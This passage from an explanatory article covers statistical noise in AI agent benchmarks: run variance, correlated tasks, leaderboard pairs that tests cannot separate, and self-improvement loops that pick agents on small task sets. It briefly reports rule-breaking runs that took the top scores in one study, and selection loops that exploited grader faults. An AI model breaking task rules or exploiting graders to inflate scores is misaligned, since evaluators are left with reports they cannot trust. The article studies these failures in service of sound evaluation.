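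A developer who treats every run as a separate task will therefore be too confident. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent on 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5. With more runs per task, the incorrect figure kept falling towards zero, while the correct one levelled off. McNemar's test would also be unreliable if a developer entered 100 pairs of runs from 20 tasks as 100 separate tasks. The safer approach is to average the runs on each task, subtract one agent's average from the other's, and analyse the 20 differences.

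Lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words) instead of repeating runs can merely move the noise from runs to tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the example of a model that answers true-or-false questions, with probabilities of being correct spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1. The run variance disappears, but the task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang similarly found more run noise at a temperature of 0.8 and more task noise at 0.2, with about the same total.

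### How much one agent's score varies between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run noise directly. They made six agents by combining three language models with two scaffolds (the tools and code through which a model acts), and tested each agent at its usual temperature and at temperature zero. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times.

A "run" here is one full sweep of an agent through all 500 tasks. Across runs, the standard deviation of an agent's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation for any of the six agents, and increased it for some. It also lowered one agent's accuracy from 31.4% to 20.4%, so the developer's measurement would not have reflected that agent's accuracy at its original temperature.

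Small differences early in an attempt can decide the outcome. In one case at temperature zero, two attempts at the same task began with 93 identical tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). One then searched a single file, while the other searched the whole directory. The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

The variation looks small because 500 tasks average out most of the luck. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a run variance W of about 0.11 per task. With that variance, scores on a fixed set of 20 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points across sweeps, and two sweeps by the same agent would disagree on about 22% of tasks. The disagreement is about 5% for the most consistent configuration and about 32% for the least consistent. An agent can therefore differ from an identical copy of itself on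 four or five tasks out of 20, so when a developer studies the tasks on which two agents differ to learn what one does better, the differences may be mostly luck.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement 80% of the time takes about nine runs per agent, using a 5% significance level and the median standard deviation. Their formula is

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8.

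Nine runs in their sense are 4,500 attempts per agent. Detecting a 1-point improvement would take 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts per agent. A developer with only 20 tasks and the same noise per attempt would also need to run each task about 36 times, or 720 attempts per agent, to detect a 5-point gap between two agents' pass rates on those tasks.

These estimates account for run noise, but not for the chance that another 500 tasks would favor the other agent. Suppose the difference between the agents' pass probabilities varied from task to task as much as in the "mostly run noise" example (T = 0.0475). The nine runs, which are enough to detect a 2-point advantage on SWE-bench Verified, would then detect one on software issues in general only about 38% of the time.

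Repeated runs also measure an agent's consistency, which average accuracy does not capture. One of the agents solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If users need an agent to succeed every time, a developer might reasonably prefer a more consistent agent with a slightly lower average.

### Tasks from the same source

Repeated runs are an extreme case of related tasks, such as those from the same code repository, template or customer complaint. Survey statisticians measure how much information such tasks lose with the design effect. For s tasks from each source, it is

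1 + (s − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between results on two tasks from the same source. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of unrelated tasks that would be equally informative. The same formula explains the result for five runs on each of 20 tasks. In Miller's example ρ is 1/3, the design effect is 2.33, and 100 runs count as 43.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of drawing problems from fewer sources in two benchmarks. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, creates many versions of each school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. For a small mathematics model, the score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so another problem from the same template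 added little information. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same repository can be quite different and the correlation was typically 0.037. Forty tasks from two repositories were equivalent to about 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. A set of 20 tasks, five from each of four sources, would count as about 17 unrelated tasks with Qiu's SWE-bench correlation but only about five with the GSM-Symbolic one.

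*Adding Error Bars to Evals* had already recommended clustered standard errors for groups of related questions. These account for the correlations within each group, which are estimated from the results. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

Miller's method can also compare agents, by applying the correction to the differences between their scores. Clustering can affect a ranking less than it affects a score, because if all the tasks from one repository are hard for both agents, that shared difficulty mostly cancels out. Qiu found that the typical correlation within a repository fell from 0.034 to 0.012 after accounting for task difficulty, which suggests that much of the effect of clustering would disappear in a comparison. The effect would remain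 if one agent were particularly good with a repository's code.

Clustered errors need a reasonable number of groups, and a 20-task set may have only a few. When Qiu resampled whole repositories to build intervals for 40 tasks, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time if the tasks came from two repositories and never if they came from one. An evaluation that draws on a single source contains no information about how much other sources would differ. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier results on the same benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier agents were nearly as useful as results from ten. The correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for most agents, so the estimate fits a typical agent better than any particular one.

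A developer can avoid much of the problem when choosing the tasks. Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a slightly more stable score than choosing 40 at random, because it covered most of the repositories every time. Writing more versions of each template hardly helps when there are only a few templates. With the correlation found in GSM-Symbolic, going from five to ten problems per template doubles the number of runs but reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

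## What do records of real agent benchmarks show?

The calculations so far assumed the agents' true accuracies. Some public benchmarks publish every agent's result on every task, so researchers can check the calculations against real data. They can count how many pairs of agents a benchmark separates, or hide some of the tasks and see whether the rest lead to the same conclusion.

### Unresolved pairs on seven benchmarks

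Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe one large collection of this kind. They tested agents built on nine language models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Because their budget was limited, the researchers used a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified instead of all 500 tasks, and ran most evaluations only once per task.

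Srinivasan and Menzies extracted 58,197 runs from the leaderboard's public logs. They discarded the benchmarks with incomplete records and kept 262 entries on seven others. Each entry is one agent's results on a whole benchmark. They compared all 5,371 pairs of entries on the same benchmark using the exact McNemar test, which uses only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails.

Thousands of tests produce many false alarms if each one allows a 5% error rate. Srinivasan and Menzies therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences below 5%. With m pairs, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 5% × k/m. The k pairs with the smallest p-values count as different, and the rest are unresolved. The results were:

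| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Unresolved pairs | Gap needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 15 | 21.9% | 6.6 points |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | 35 | 32.4% | 13.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software issues) | 48 | 34 | 40.1% | 20.7 points |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing scientific results) | 45 | 61 | 67.5% | 24.9 points |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 47 | 79.8% | 30.2 points |
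| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 38 | 100% | 12.2 points |
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 33 | 32 | 100% | 22.8 points |

The last column comes from simulations that reproduce how often the real agents disagreed and use the uncorrected test. On the 48 SWE-bench tasks, two agents must be 20.7 points apart for the test to detect the difference 80% of the time. By the earlier formulas, a gap of 6 points, about 30% as large, is enough to pick the better agent 80% of the time. With the same pattern of disagreement, a significant result on 20 tasks would require a gap of more than 30 points.

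The correction adds little to the SWE-bench figure, since 36.9% of pairs remain unresolved without it. It lowers the p-value cut-off only from 5% to about 3% because so many pairs pass. The much stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of pairs, leaves 62.6% unresolved. On SciCode, about 16 of the 703 pairs pass the uncorrected test, no more than chance could produce among equally accurate agents, and none pass after correction.

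### Why the number of tasks does not predict these figures

The two largest sets have the fewest unresolved pairs, but among the others, more tasks do not always mean fewer unresolved pairs. SciCode separates no pairs of agents with 65 tasks, while SWE-bench Verified Mini separates 60% of them with 48. TAU-bench Airline has 50 tasks and twice the share of unresolved pairs of SWE-bench Verified Mini.

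To separate two agents, the exact test requires a lead of at least six tasks. On AssistantBench, six tasks are 18.2 points, but the best and worst entries are only 15.2 points apart, so the test could not have separated any pair. On SciCode, six tasks are 9.2 points, exactly the gap between the best and worst entries. SciCode's problems are so hard that the agents Kapoor and colleagues tested always solved fewer than 10% of them.

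The scoring rule probably narrowed these ranges. AssistantBench gives partial credit, and the 12 entries that Kapoor and colleagues list for it score between 2.0% and 38.8%. Srinivasan and Menzies needed pass-or-fail results, so they counted only exact matches as passes. On SciCode, they passed an agent only if it completed the whole problem, although the leaderboard also records the smaller steps. Counting partial credit and completed steps might have separated some of these agents.

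The accuracy gap needed to rank two agents also depends on how often one solves a task that the other fails. With 50 tasks, the TAU-bench comparison needs a gap of 30.2 points for 80% power, while the formula for separate samples of 50 tasks gives about 27. Testing both agents on the same tasks therefore seems to help very little on TAU-bench, even allowing for the exact test being stricter than the formula. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, agents more often solve and fail the same tasks, so a smaller gap is enough.

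The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) compares scaffolds running the same model, and for one pair the smaller benchmark gave the clearer result. On Claw Lite, SWE-agent alone solved 17 tasks and mini-SWE-agent alone solved three. This 17.5-point lead was significant even after a correction for 12 comparisons. On SWE-bench Lite the split was 16 to 7, a 3-point lead with a p-value of 0.093 before any correction. The percentages imply 80 tasks on Claw Lite and 300 on SWE-bench Lite. The lead on Claw Lite was almost six times as large, which outweighed the smaller number of tasks.

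*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared neighbouring entries on several versions of SWE-bench. The exact test separated none of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty on Verified, which has 500 tasks, and none of 29 on Lite. On the full test set of 2,294 tasks, it separated 14 of 23. Scores on the full set ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, while the top thirty on Verified were within 8.8 points of each other. The full set had both more tasks and a wider range of scores, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the separation.

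Liu and colleagues also counted the tasks that can affect a particular comparison. The top ten agents on Verified all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, which leaves 164 that distinguish between any of them. The top two both solved 396 tasks, and each solved 18 that the other failed, so only 36 tasks distinguished them. Twenty random tasks from Verified would include, on average, about 6.6 that distinguish between any of the top ten and 1.4 that distinguish the top two. Across all 134 entries, by contrast, 94% of the tasks distinguish some agents. A set of tasks that distinguished early versions of an agent well can therefore become much less informative as the versions improve.

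### Close ranks at the top

Developers usually choose among good agents, so a benchmark's ability to separate the top of the leaderboard matters more than the share of all pairs it can separate. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) divided the top ten agents on several leaderboards into tiers, starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the current one. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers in September 2024, but two years later the top ten spanned only 3.6 points and formed a single tier.

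None of the 45 pairs of agents in that top ten differed significantly, and neither did any pair in the top ten of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Dong and colleagues estimate that their test on SWE-bench Verified would detect a gap of about 6.3 points 80% of the time, but the largest gap between agents next to each other in the ranking was 1.4 points. The agents still had room to improve, since each solved 76% to 80% of the tasks and together they solved 91%.

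Newer models on a harder benchmark show a similar pattern. *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests how computer-using agents handle conflicts with other agents, compared ten models and found significant differences in 21 of the 45 pairs. Most of these pairs involved one of the three weakest models. Claude Opus 5 led with 25.2%, but its lead over the next six models was not significant. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.7% with a larger step limit, but its 3.5-point lead over Claude Opus 5 was not significant after correction.

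In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) asks whether a lead also holds under a different mix of tasks. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks unevenly from 12 code repositories, so Huang rescored the agents giving every repository equal weight. Huang called a lead "stable" if its 95% interval excluded zero, it was at least 2 points, and the reweighting did not change the conclusion. A pair was "underpowered" if the interval included zero or the gap was below 2 points.

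Of the 45 pairs in the top ten, five were stable, 39 were underpowered and one depended on how the repositories were weighted. These counts are based on intervals that treat each pair as the only comparison. When Huang widened the intervals to cover all 45 pairs at once, every interval included zero. More data would help slightly less than the word "underpowered" suggests, because the word also covers gaps that are too small to matter.

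Weighting each repository equally also changed which entry ranked first. Two entries had tied for first at 79.2%, and one of them fell to 76.8%. An entry that had scored 78.8% took first place with 78.0%. Both new scores have intervals about 15 points wide, so the new order is no better established than the old one. A developer whose requests come mostly from one or two repositories would learn more from results on those repositories than from either average.

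On tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark, all six pairs among four agents were underpowered. On AgentRewardBench, which records web agents, four of six pairs were stable, but the winner depended on the grader. Human experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while an automatic judge based on GPT-4o-mini ranked GPT-4o first. More tasks would make each ranking more precise but would not settle which grader to trust.

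Grading errors also affect how agents rank on SWE-bench Verified. Dong and colleagues used results from a stricter set of tests. For the median agent, these tests rejected 17.7% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted. The rejection rate varied between agents by about 2 percentage points, while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the scores reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied.

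Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the original order of neighbouring agents was probably noise. Better grading can still help identify the leading group without adding tasks. Among the top thirty agents, the stricter tests reduced the number that could not be distinguished from the leader from 23 to five.

### Replaying a finished benchmark with tasks hidden

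*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) examines how much of a benchmark an evaluator needs to run to reach the same conclusion as the full benchmark. The study takes finished results for two agents, A and B, reveals them task by task in a random order, and stops at a chosen share of the benchmark. It then resamples the revealed tasks many times. If at least 95% of the resamples give the same answer on whether A leads, and the revealed tasks cover each repository, difficulty level or subject area roughly in proportion, the procedure accepts that answer. Otherwise it leaves the pair unresolved.

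Huang repeated this with 500 task orders for each comparison, or 2,000 on tau-bench, and called a share of the tasks sufficient if it met four conditions:

- When A does not lead on the finished benchmark, the procedure wrongly concludes that A leads at most 5% of the time.
- When A does lead, the procedure wrongly concludes the opposite at most 5% of the time.
- At most 5% of cases end in a conclusion without covering the required groups.
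- At most 25% of cases remain unresolved.

Without the last condition, a procedure could look accurate by deciding only the easy pairs. Huang tested shares from 5% to 95% in five-point steps. The threshold in the following table is the lead over B that A must exceed, so at zero points A only has to score higher than B.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Sufficient share, 0-point threshold | 5-point threshold | 10-point threshold |
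|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | none up to 95% | 55% | 35% |

The smallest sufficient share, 15% of AppWorld, is 88 tasks. A quarter of tau-bench is 70 tasks, and 90% of SWE-bench Verified is about 450. None of these results supports using only 20 tasks to rank agents by Huang's standard, although that standard is much stricter than picking the agent with the higher score.

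On the two SWE-bench sets, the procedure was usually right when it reached a conclusion, but it often didn't reach one. With 25% of the tasks, it met the limits on errors and coverage on both sets but left 93.6% of comparisons unresolved on Verified and 55.9% on Lite. Even with 95% of Lite's tasks, it left 27.3% unresolved, just above the limit. The coverage rule was partly responsible, since 75% of Lite's tasks were enough when Huang allowed each repository to fall one task short of its quota.

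Raising the threshold reduces the number of tasks needed on Lite because many of its agents have similar scores. It may take nearly all the tasks to establish which of two such agents is ahead, but far fewer to establish that neither leads by more than 10 points. Raising the threshold can increase the number of tasks needed when many pairs have gaps close to the new threshold. The tau-bench figures are less reliable than the others because they come from only four agents, which form six pairs.

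Running tasks in random order also matters. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much to run as the full set, but it always missed part of the required mix of subject areas and led to several wrong conclusions.

### Why matching a finished benchmark is an easier target

Huang states that the study measures agreement with finished records and does not predict performance on future tasks. Agreement is easier to achieve than accurate prediction because the revealed tasks are part of the finished benchmark. Once an evaluator has seen 90% of the tasks, only the other 10% can change the result. When the evaluator has seen every task, agreement is perfect even if the benchmark has ranked the agents in the wrong order.

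Suppose two agents have exactly the same true accuracy, and an evaluator reveals a random share f of the tasks. The lead on those tasks and the lead on the full set have a correlation of √f. By the normal approximation, ignoring ties, they favour the same agent with probability

1/2 + arcsin(√f) / π.

When two agents are equally accurate, the one that leads on a random subset of the tasks also leads on the full benchmark 67% of the time if the subset contains a quarter of the tasks, 75% if it contains half and 90% if it contains nine-tenths. The partial evaluation therefore looks more reliable as the subset grows, even though neither agent is better.

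When two agents differ only slightly in true accuracy, even the full benchmark can rank them wrongly. If they are 1 point apart and get different results on 20% of tasks, a 500-task benchmark puts the better one ahead only about 69% of the time. A shorter evaluation that always reproduced the benchmark's ranking would also be right about 69% of the time. The same caution applies to the curves that Yauney and colleagues calculated from question benchmarks, because those curves also show agreement with a full set.

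A replay also treats each recorded pass or failure as final. If an agent solved a task by luck, that pass counts in both the partial evaluation and the finished benchmark, so it never causes them to disagree. In a new evaluation, results would vary because of both new tasks and new runs.

### What repeated runs add

Liu and colleagues found five combinations of model and scaffold that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified more than once, which gives a rough idea of how much a result can change. The highest and lowest scores for the same combination differed by 13 to 116 tasks, with a median of 27 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points. The median is more than half of the 8.8-point range of the top thirty entries. But the developers may have changed their scaffolds between submissions, and Bjarnason and colleagues found much less variation when they kept everything fixed.

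*Identical Runs, Different Results* provides a more controlled check, in which six combinations of agent and model each attempted one task 52 times under the same settings. The task was to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the program's AUC on flights the agents had not seen, so it was continuous rather than pass-or-fail. The median standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107, while the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095 on average, so the weaker combination often came out ahead in comparisons based on three runs.

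The study could still detect a real improvement with enough runs. Replacing one model with a larger one from the same family raised the average score by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors. Yet a developer who ran each model once would see the smaller one finish ahead 28% of the time. The improvement was 0.87 standard deviations of a single run, so the normal approximation gives Φ(−0.87/√2), or 27%. The approximation works well here, although the scores are of a different kind.

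A few runs can be useful even when they are too few to rank agents. Running a combination three times and keeping the best program raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the larger model did. This only works if someone checks the programs first, because ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about how to use the data, and those ten had the seven highest scores among them.

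The differences between combinations also shrank when the researchers tested the same programs on flights from the following year, with the range of the six averages falling from 0.0095 to 0.0021. More runs on the original data would have given a more precise estimate of the first range but no way to predict the second. The study covers a single task, so it cannot show how the ranking would vary across tasks, which is usually the main concern with a 20-task set.

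### An unresolved pair can still have a likely winner

The entries in an unresolved pair may still differ in accuracy. Srinivasan and Menzies counted a pair as demonstrably close if the 90% interval for the gap between its two entries lay entirely within 10 points of zero. Only 4.8% of pairs on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 0.2% on TAU-bench Airline met this test, so most of the unresolved pairs on those benchmarks could have gaps large enough to matter. On SciCode, 75.7% of pairs met it, because almost all the agents failed almost all the problems.

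Unresolved pairs can provide very different amounts of evidence to a developer who has to choose between two agents. In one comparison in *Terminal Agents*, OpenHands solved 16 tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed, and mini-SWE-agent solved eight that OpenHands failed. The p-value was 15%, so the pair is unresolved. But if the developer considered all values of OpenHands's share of the discordant tasks equally likely before the evaluation, the probability that OpenHands is the better agent is 95% after this split.

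Adjacent agents near the top of SWE-bench Verified are much closer. Liu and colleagues report a median gap of one task and a median of 61 discordant tasks, which corresponds to a split of 31 to 30. The same calculation gives the leader a 55% chance of being better. A significance test finds no significant difference in either pair, although choosing the leader is fairly safe in the earlier pair and almost a random choice in this one.

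The 95% figure depends on the starting assumption, which treats large differences between agents as quite likely. A developer comparing two minor variations of the same prompt should expect a small gap and be less confident. The calculation also assumes that the pair was chosen in advance. If OpenHands had been the highest scorer among ten agents, its lead would be partly the result of selection.

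Even so, when two agents cost the same, the leader is still the best guess. When costs differ, the size of the lead matters as well. The top entry on SWE-bench Verified Mini cost $170.78 for 48 tasks, while another entry cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer. The test does not separate them, but treating them as equal would favour the cheaper agent without considering the price of each additional solved issue. That price is about $20 based on the observed results, or about $39 if the true gap is half as large. A team that would otherwise pay an engineer to fix those issues might reasonably choose the more expensive agent at either price.

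## What happens when a small task set is used to select agents again and again?

Developers increasingly use software, usually built on a language model, to improve an agent. The software analyzes the agent's failures and proposes a change to its prompt, tools or code, but leaves the agent's own language model unchanged. It runs the changed agent (the candidate) on a small evaluation set, replaces the current version (the incumbent) if the candidate scores higher, and then repeats the process. VideoEvolve and KPHarness are both loops of this kind. One comparison on 20 tasks is weak evidence, and a loop may make dozens of them, each testing a new candidate against the winner of the last.

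### How often luck gets a candidate accepted

Suppose a candidate and the incumbent both have a true accuracy of 50%, and each attempts its own random sample of 20 tasks. They tie 12.5% of the time, and the candidate leads in half of the remaining cases, so the loop accepts it 43.7% of the time. If the results of different rounds are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of ten equally good candidates is

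1 − (1 − 0.437)^10 = 99.7%.

The loop would accept 4.4 of the ten candidates on average, and the agent would be no better at the end. Giving both agents the same tasks hardly changes this. If they get different results on 20% of tasks, an equally good candidate passes the rule 39.9% of the time, and at least one of ten such candidates passes 99.4% of the time.

Rounds are independent only if each one uses new tasks and runs the incumbent again. Most loops reuse the same tasks and keep the incumbent's recorded score, so after a lucky score, later candidates have to beat that score. If the agents' scores still vary independently, the loop accepts at least one of ten equally good candidates 87% of the time, and 1.6 of them on average. The final agent's recorded score averages 67.5%, although its true accuracy is 50%. If every pair of agents differs on 20% of tasks, this false gain falls from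 17.5 points to about 11.

An incumbent with a lucky score also blocks real improvements. Suppose an agent with a true accuracy of 50% happened to pass 14 of the 20 tasks. A candidate with a true accuracy of 60% must pass at least 15 to replace it, which happens only 12.6% of the time. If the incumbent were also run again, the candidate would score higher 68.5% of the time. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a search in which one unusually high score led to eight rejections in a row. The researchers then began measuring each new incumbent again before judging the next candidate. In another search, three accepted candidates scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 at first, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again.

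Real candidates differ in quality, and most may be worse than the incumbent. Suppose one candidate in ten is 5 points better and the other nine are 5 points worse, 20% of tasks are discordant, and each round uses a new sample of tasks. The rule accepts 60% of the better candidates and 22% of the worse ones. About 77% of the accepted changes then make the agent worse, and its true accuracy falls by an average of 0.7 points per round. At least 27% of the candidates would have to be better to keep accuracy from falling. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models rewrote their own instructions, and only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting.

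### Two sources of variation

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, the largest study of these loops, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,030 complete searches with seven search methods, six language models and four benchmarks, and tested the resulting agents in more than two million runs. They divided Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks into 18 for training, 18 for validation and 53 for testing, and kept the test tasks out of the search. The search methods learn from failures on the training tasks and mostly use the validation tasks to decide which changes to keep.

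A search method's test score can vary for two reasons. The same agent gets different scores when it attempts the same tasks again, with a standard deviation of σ. Repeating the whole search also produces a different agent, and the true quality of these agents has a standard deviation of τ. The variance of a score from one search and one evaluation is therefore

σ² + τ².

Comparing a finished agent with its starting version involves only σ. Comparing two search methods also involves τ, because either method might produce a better or worse agent if run again. Zeng and colleagues estimated σ by evaluating each agent 8 or 16 times, and τ by repeating each search 8 or 16 times. On Terminal-Bench, σ was typically about 4 points. Across all four benchmarks, τ ranged from 0 to 12.3 points.

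They also collected 171 comparisons from nine papers on search methods, in which the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of these papers' main results included an error bar. To detect a true difference of Δ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each method needs

N ≈ 2 × (2.80 / Δ)² × (σ² + τ²)

searches, each followed by one evaluation. The typical combined standard deviation on Terminal-Bench is 4.1 points, so a 3.4-point difference takes 23 searches per method. The same difference takes 5 searches on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA and 19 on ALFWorld. One search on Terminal-Bench uses about 43 million tokens, so 23 of them use about a billion. Most of the variation there comes from σ, however, and evaluating each agent many times would reduce the requirement to about three searches. As with other repeated runs, these figures apply only to the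 53 test tasks.

Papers usually report one result per method. Zeng and colleagues simulated this by drawing one search and one evaluation at random for each of four methods that change an agent's instructions, skills or memory. The method with the highest score was actually the best of the four 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for a random guess, and between 51% and 73% of the time on the other three benchmarks.

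"Best" here means the highest average over all searches and evaluations, which is itself an estimate. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three of the methods averaged 73.5%, 72.7% and 71.9% on Terminal-Bench, and the study's noise estimates imply a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points for each average. The 33% is therefore partly due to how close the methods were, and choosing the wrong one would have lowered accuracy only slightly.

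### Choosing between candidates inside the loop

Zeng and colleagues also examined the choices within a search. They generated 100 skills (short documents of advice for an agent) and tested them repeatedly on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. A selector had to pick the better skill using one run per skill and task, and the remaining runs were used to check its pick. Choosing the skill with the better result was right 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin flip. Language models that read the full record of each attempt were right 45% to 49% of the time.

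The 49.7% is weaker evidence about a whole evaluation set than it seems. The study measures quality separately for each task, so each choice compares two single runs. When two skills are similar, at least half of these comparisons are ties, which the study breaks at random. A skill that is 5 percentage points more likely to pass the task has only a 52.5% chance of being chosen. A result near 50% was therefore almost inevitable. Choosing by a score over 18 or 20 tasks would work somewhat better.

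Complete searches provide stronger evidence. Zeng and colleagues took eight searches by each of two methods, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, with each of two language models. The searches had run every candidate once on the 18 validation tasks, and their records showed gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, or between one and two tasks. When the researchers ran every version eight more times on the same tasks, the measured changes were between −3.2 and +0.4 points. Since the tasks had not changed, the difference came from lucky runs.

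Luck alone would produce gains of about this size. A standard deviation of 4 points on 53 tasks corresponds to 6.9 points on 18 tasks. SkillOpt-Lite had three rounds on Terminal-Bench. If the starting agent and three candidates were equally good, the highest of their four scores would be on average 1.03 standard deviations, or about 7 points, above the mean.

Zeng and colleagues argue that loops of this kind stall because they can't identify good changes, not because good changes are scarce. To test this, they generated another 100 skills from ten training tasks and ran each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The best skill passed 57.5% of its runs, and the average was 49.2%. With only 160 runs per skill, much of this lead could be luck, and a comparison that allows for luck gives a smaller advantage. Picking the best skill for each task raised the estimated success rate to 61.8%,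 but the same procedure gave 58.4% on simulated skills of equal quality. The 3.4-point difference suggests that useful skills exist, but a developer who needs one agent can't get the full gain, because it comes from choosing a skill separately for each task.

In a further experiment, SkillOpt-Lite ran each candidate 16 times on the validation tasks instead of once, and the average final test score over 16 searches rose from 61.4% to 64.4%. With single runs, a lucky score of around 80% could stop a search within four rounds, as in the blocked-candidate example.

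### Less noisy checks on behaviour

A pass or fail result reduces a long attempt to one bit of information, so Zeng and colleagues also measured what agents did during the task. For example, they took the commands an agent used to test its own work and calculated the share whose output would reveal a failure. For the starting agent, the variance of this share between repeated runs was 57 times smaller than the variance of the final result. For the agents that the seven search methods produced, it was 13 to 57 times smaller.

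Another check measured how often an agent tested a file immediately after editing it. One search method raised this rate by 8.7 percentage points and another lowered it by 18 points, although neither change was visible in the agents' success rates. A developer can detect whether a new instruction has changed an agent's behaviour with far fewer runs than are needed to detect a change in accuracy.

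These checks do not necessarily measure success, since an agent can test its work after every edit and still write the wrong program. Zeng and colleagues recommend them for diagnosis only. To be useful for ranking, a measure has to differ between good and bad agents by more than its own noise, and the study doesn't establish that these checks do. Low variance alone is not enough. A count of how often the agent starts the task, for example, would have no variance but could not be used to tell which agent is better. Repeatedly selecting agents on such a check could also produce agents that run pointless tests.

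Repeated selection already exploits weaknesses in final scores. Zeng and colleagues re-examined large reported gains on twelve benchmarks and found that adding a single rule to the starting agent usually reproduced most of the improvement. One version of SpreadsheetBench read every spreadsheet formula as an empty cell, so telling the agent to write numbers instead of formulas raised its score by 26 to 40 points. After the researchers repaired the faulty evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Gains from grader faults are large enough for a small task set to detect every time, so repeated selection is especially good at finding these faults.

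### Requiring stronger evidence before each change

If "keep if higher" accepts too many changes, one alternative is to require a larger lead. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the rule with a statistical test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The experiments used small Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, to answer mathematics and science questions. Another language model suggested changes to their instructions, which were kept or rejected based on results on 40 problems. An acceptance counted as "false" if accuracy on a separate set of 120 problems stayed the same or fell.

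In one experiment, the starting instructions contained a harmful sentence, so removing it was a large and known improvement. In another, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. On grade-school mathematics problems, the averages per search were:

| Experiment | Model size | Changes accepted by "keep if higher" | Share of these that were false | Changes accepted by PACE |
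|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large improvement available | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 |
| One large improvement available | 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 |
| No large improvement available | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 |
| No large improvement available | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 |
| No large improvement available | 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 |

When the large improvement was available, PACE accepted only that change. False acceptances did not always lower accuracy. In the last row, every accepted change was false, but average accuracy stayed the same. The smallest model lost 4.9 points.

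PACE runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and uses only the discordant ones. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the candidate each time. The stake grows by a factor of 1.5 if the candidate wins and shrinks by a factor of 0.5 if the incumbent wins. PACE accepts the candidate when the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. A short sequence might look like this:

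| Discordant task | Agent that passes | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidate | 1.50 |
| 2 | Candidate | 2.25 |
| 3 | Incumbent | 1.13 |
| 4 | Candidate | 1.69 |
| 5 | Candidate | 2.53 |

The candidate has won four of the five discordant tasks but is still far from acceptance. Five more wins would bring the stake to 19.2, just short of the threshold, and a sixth would bring it to 28.8. A candidate with no losses would need eight wins in total.

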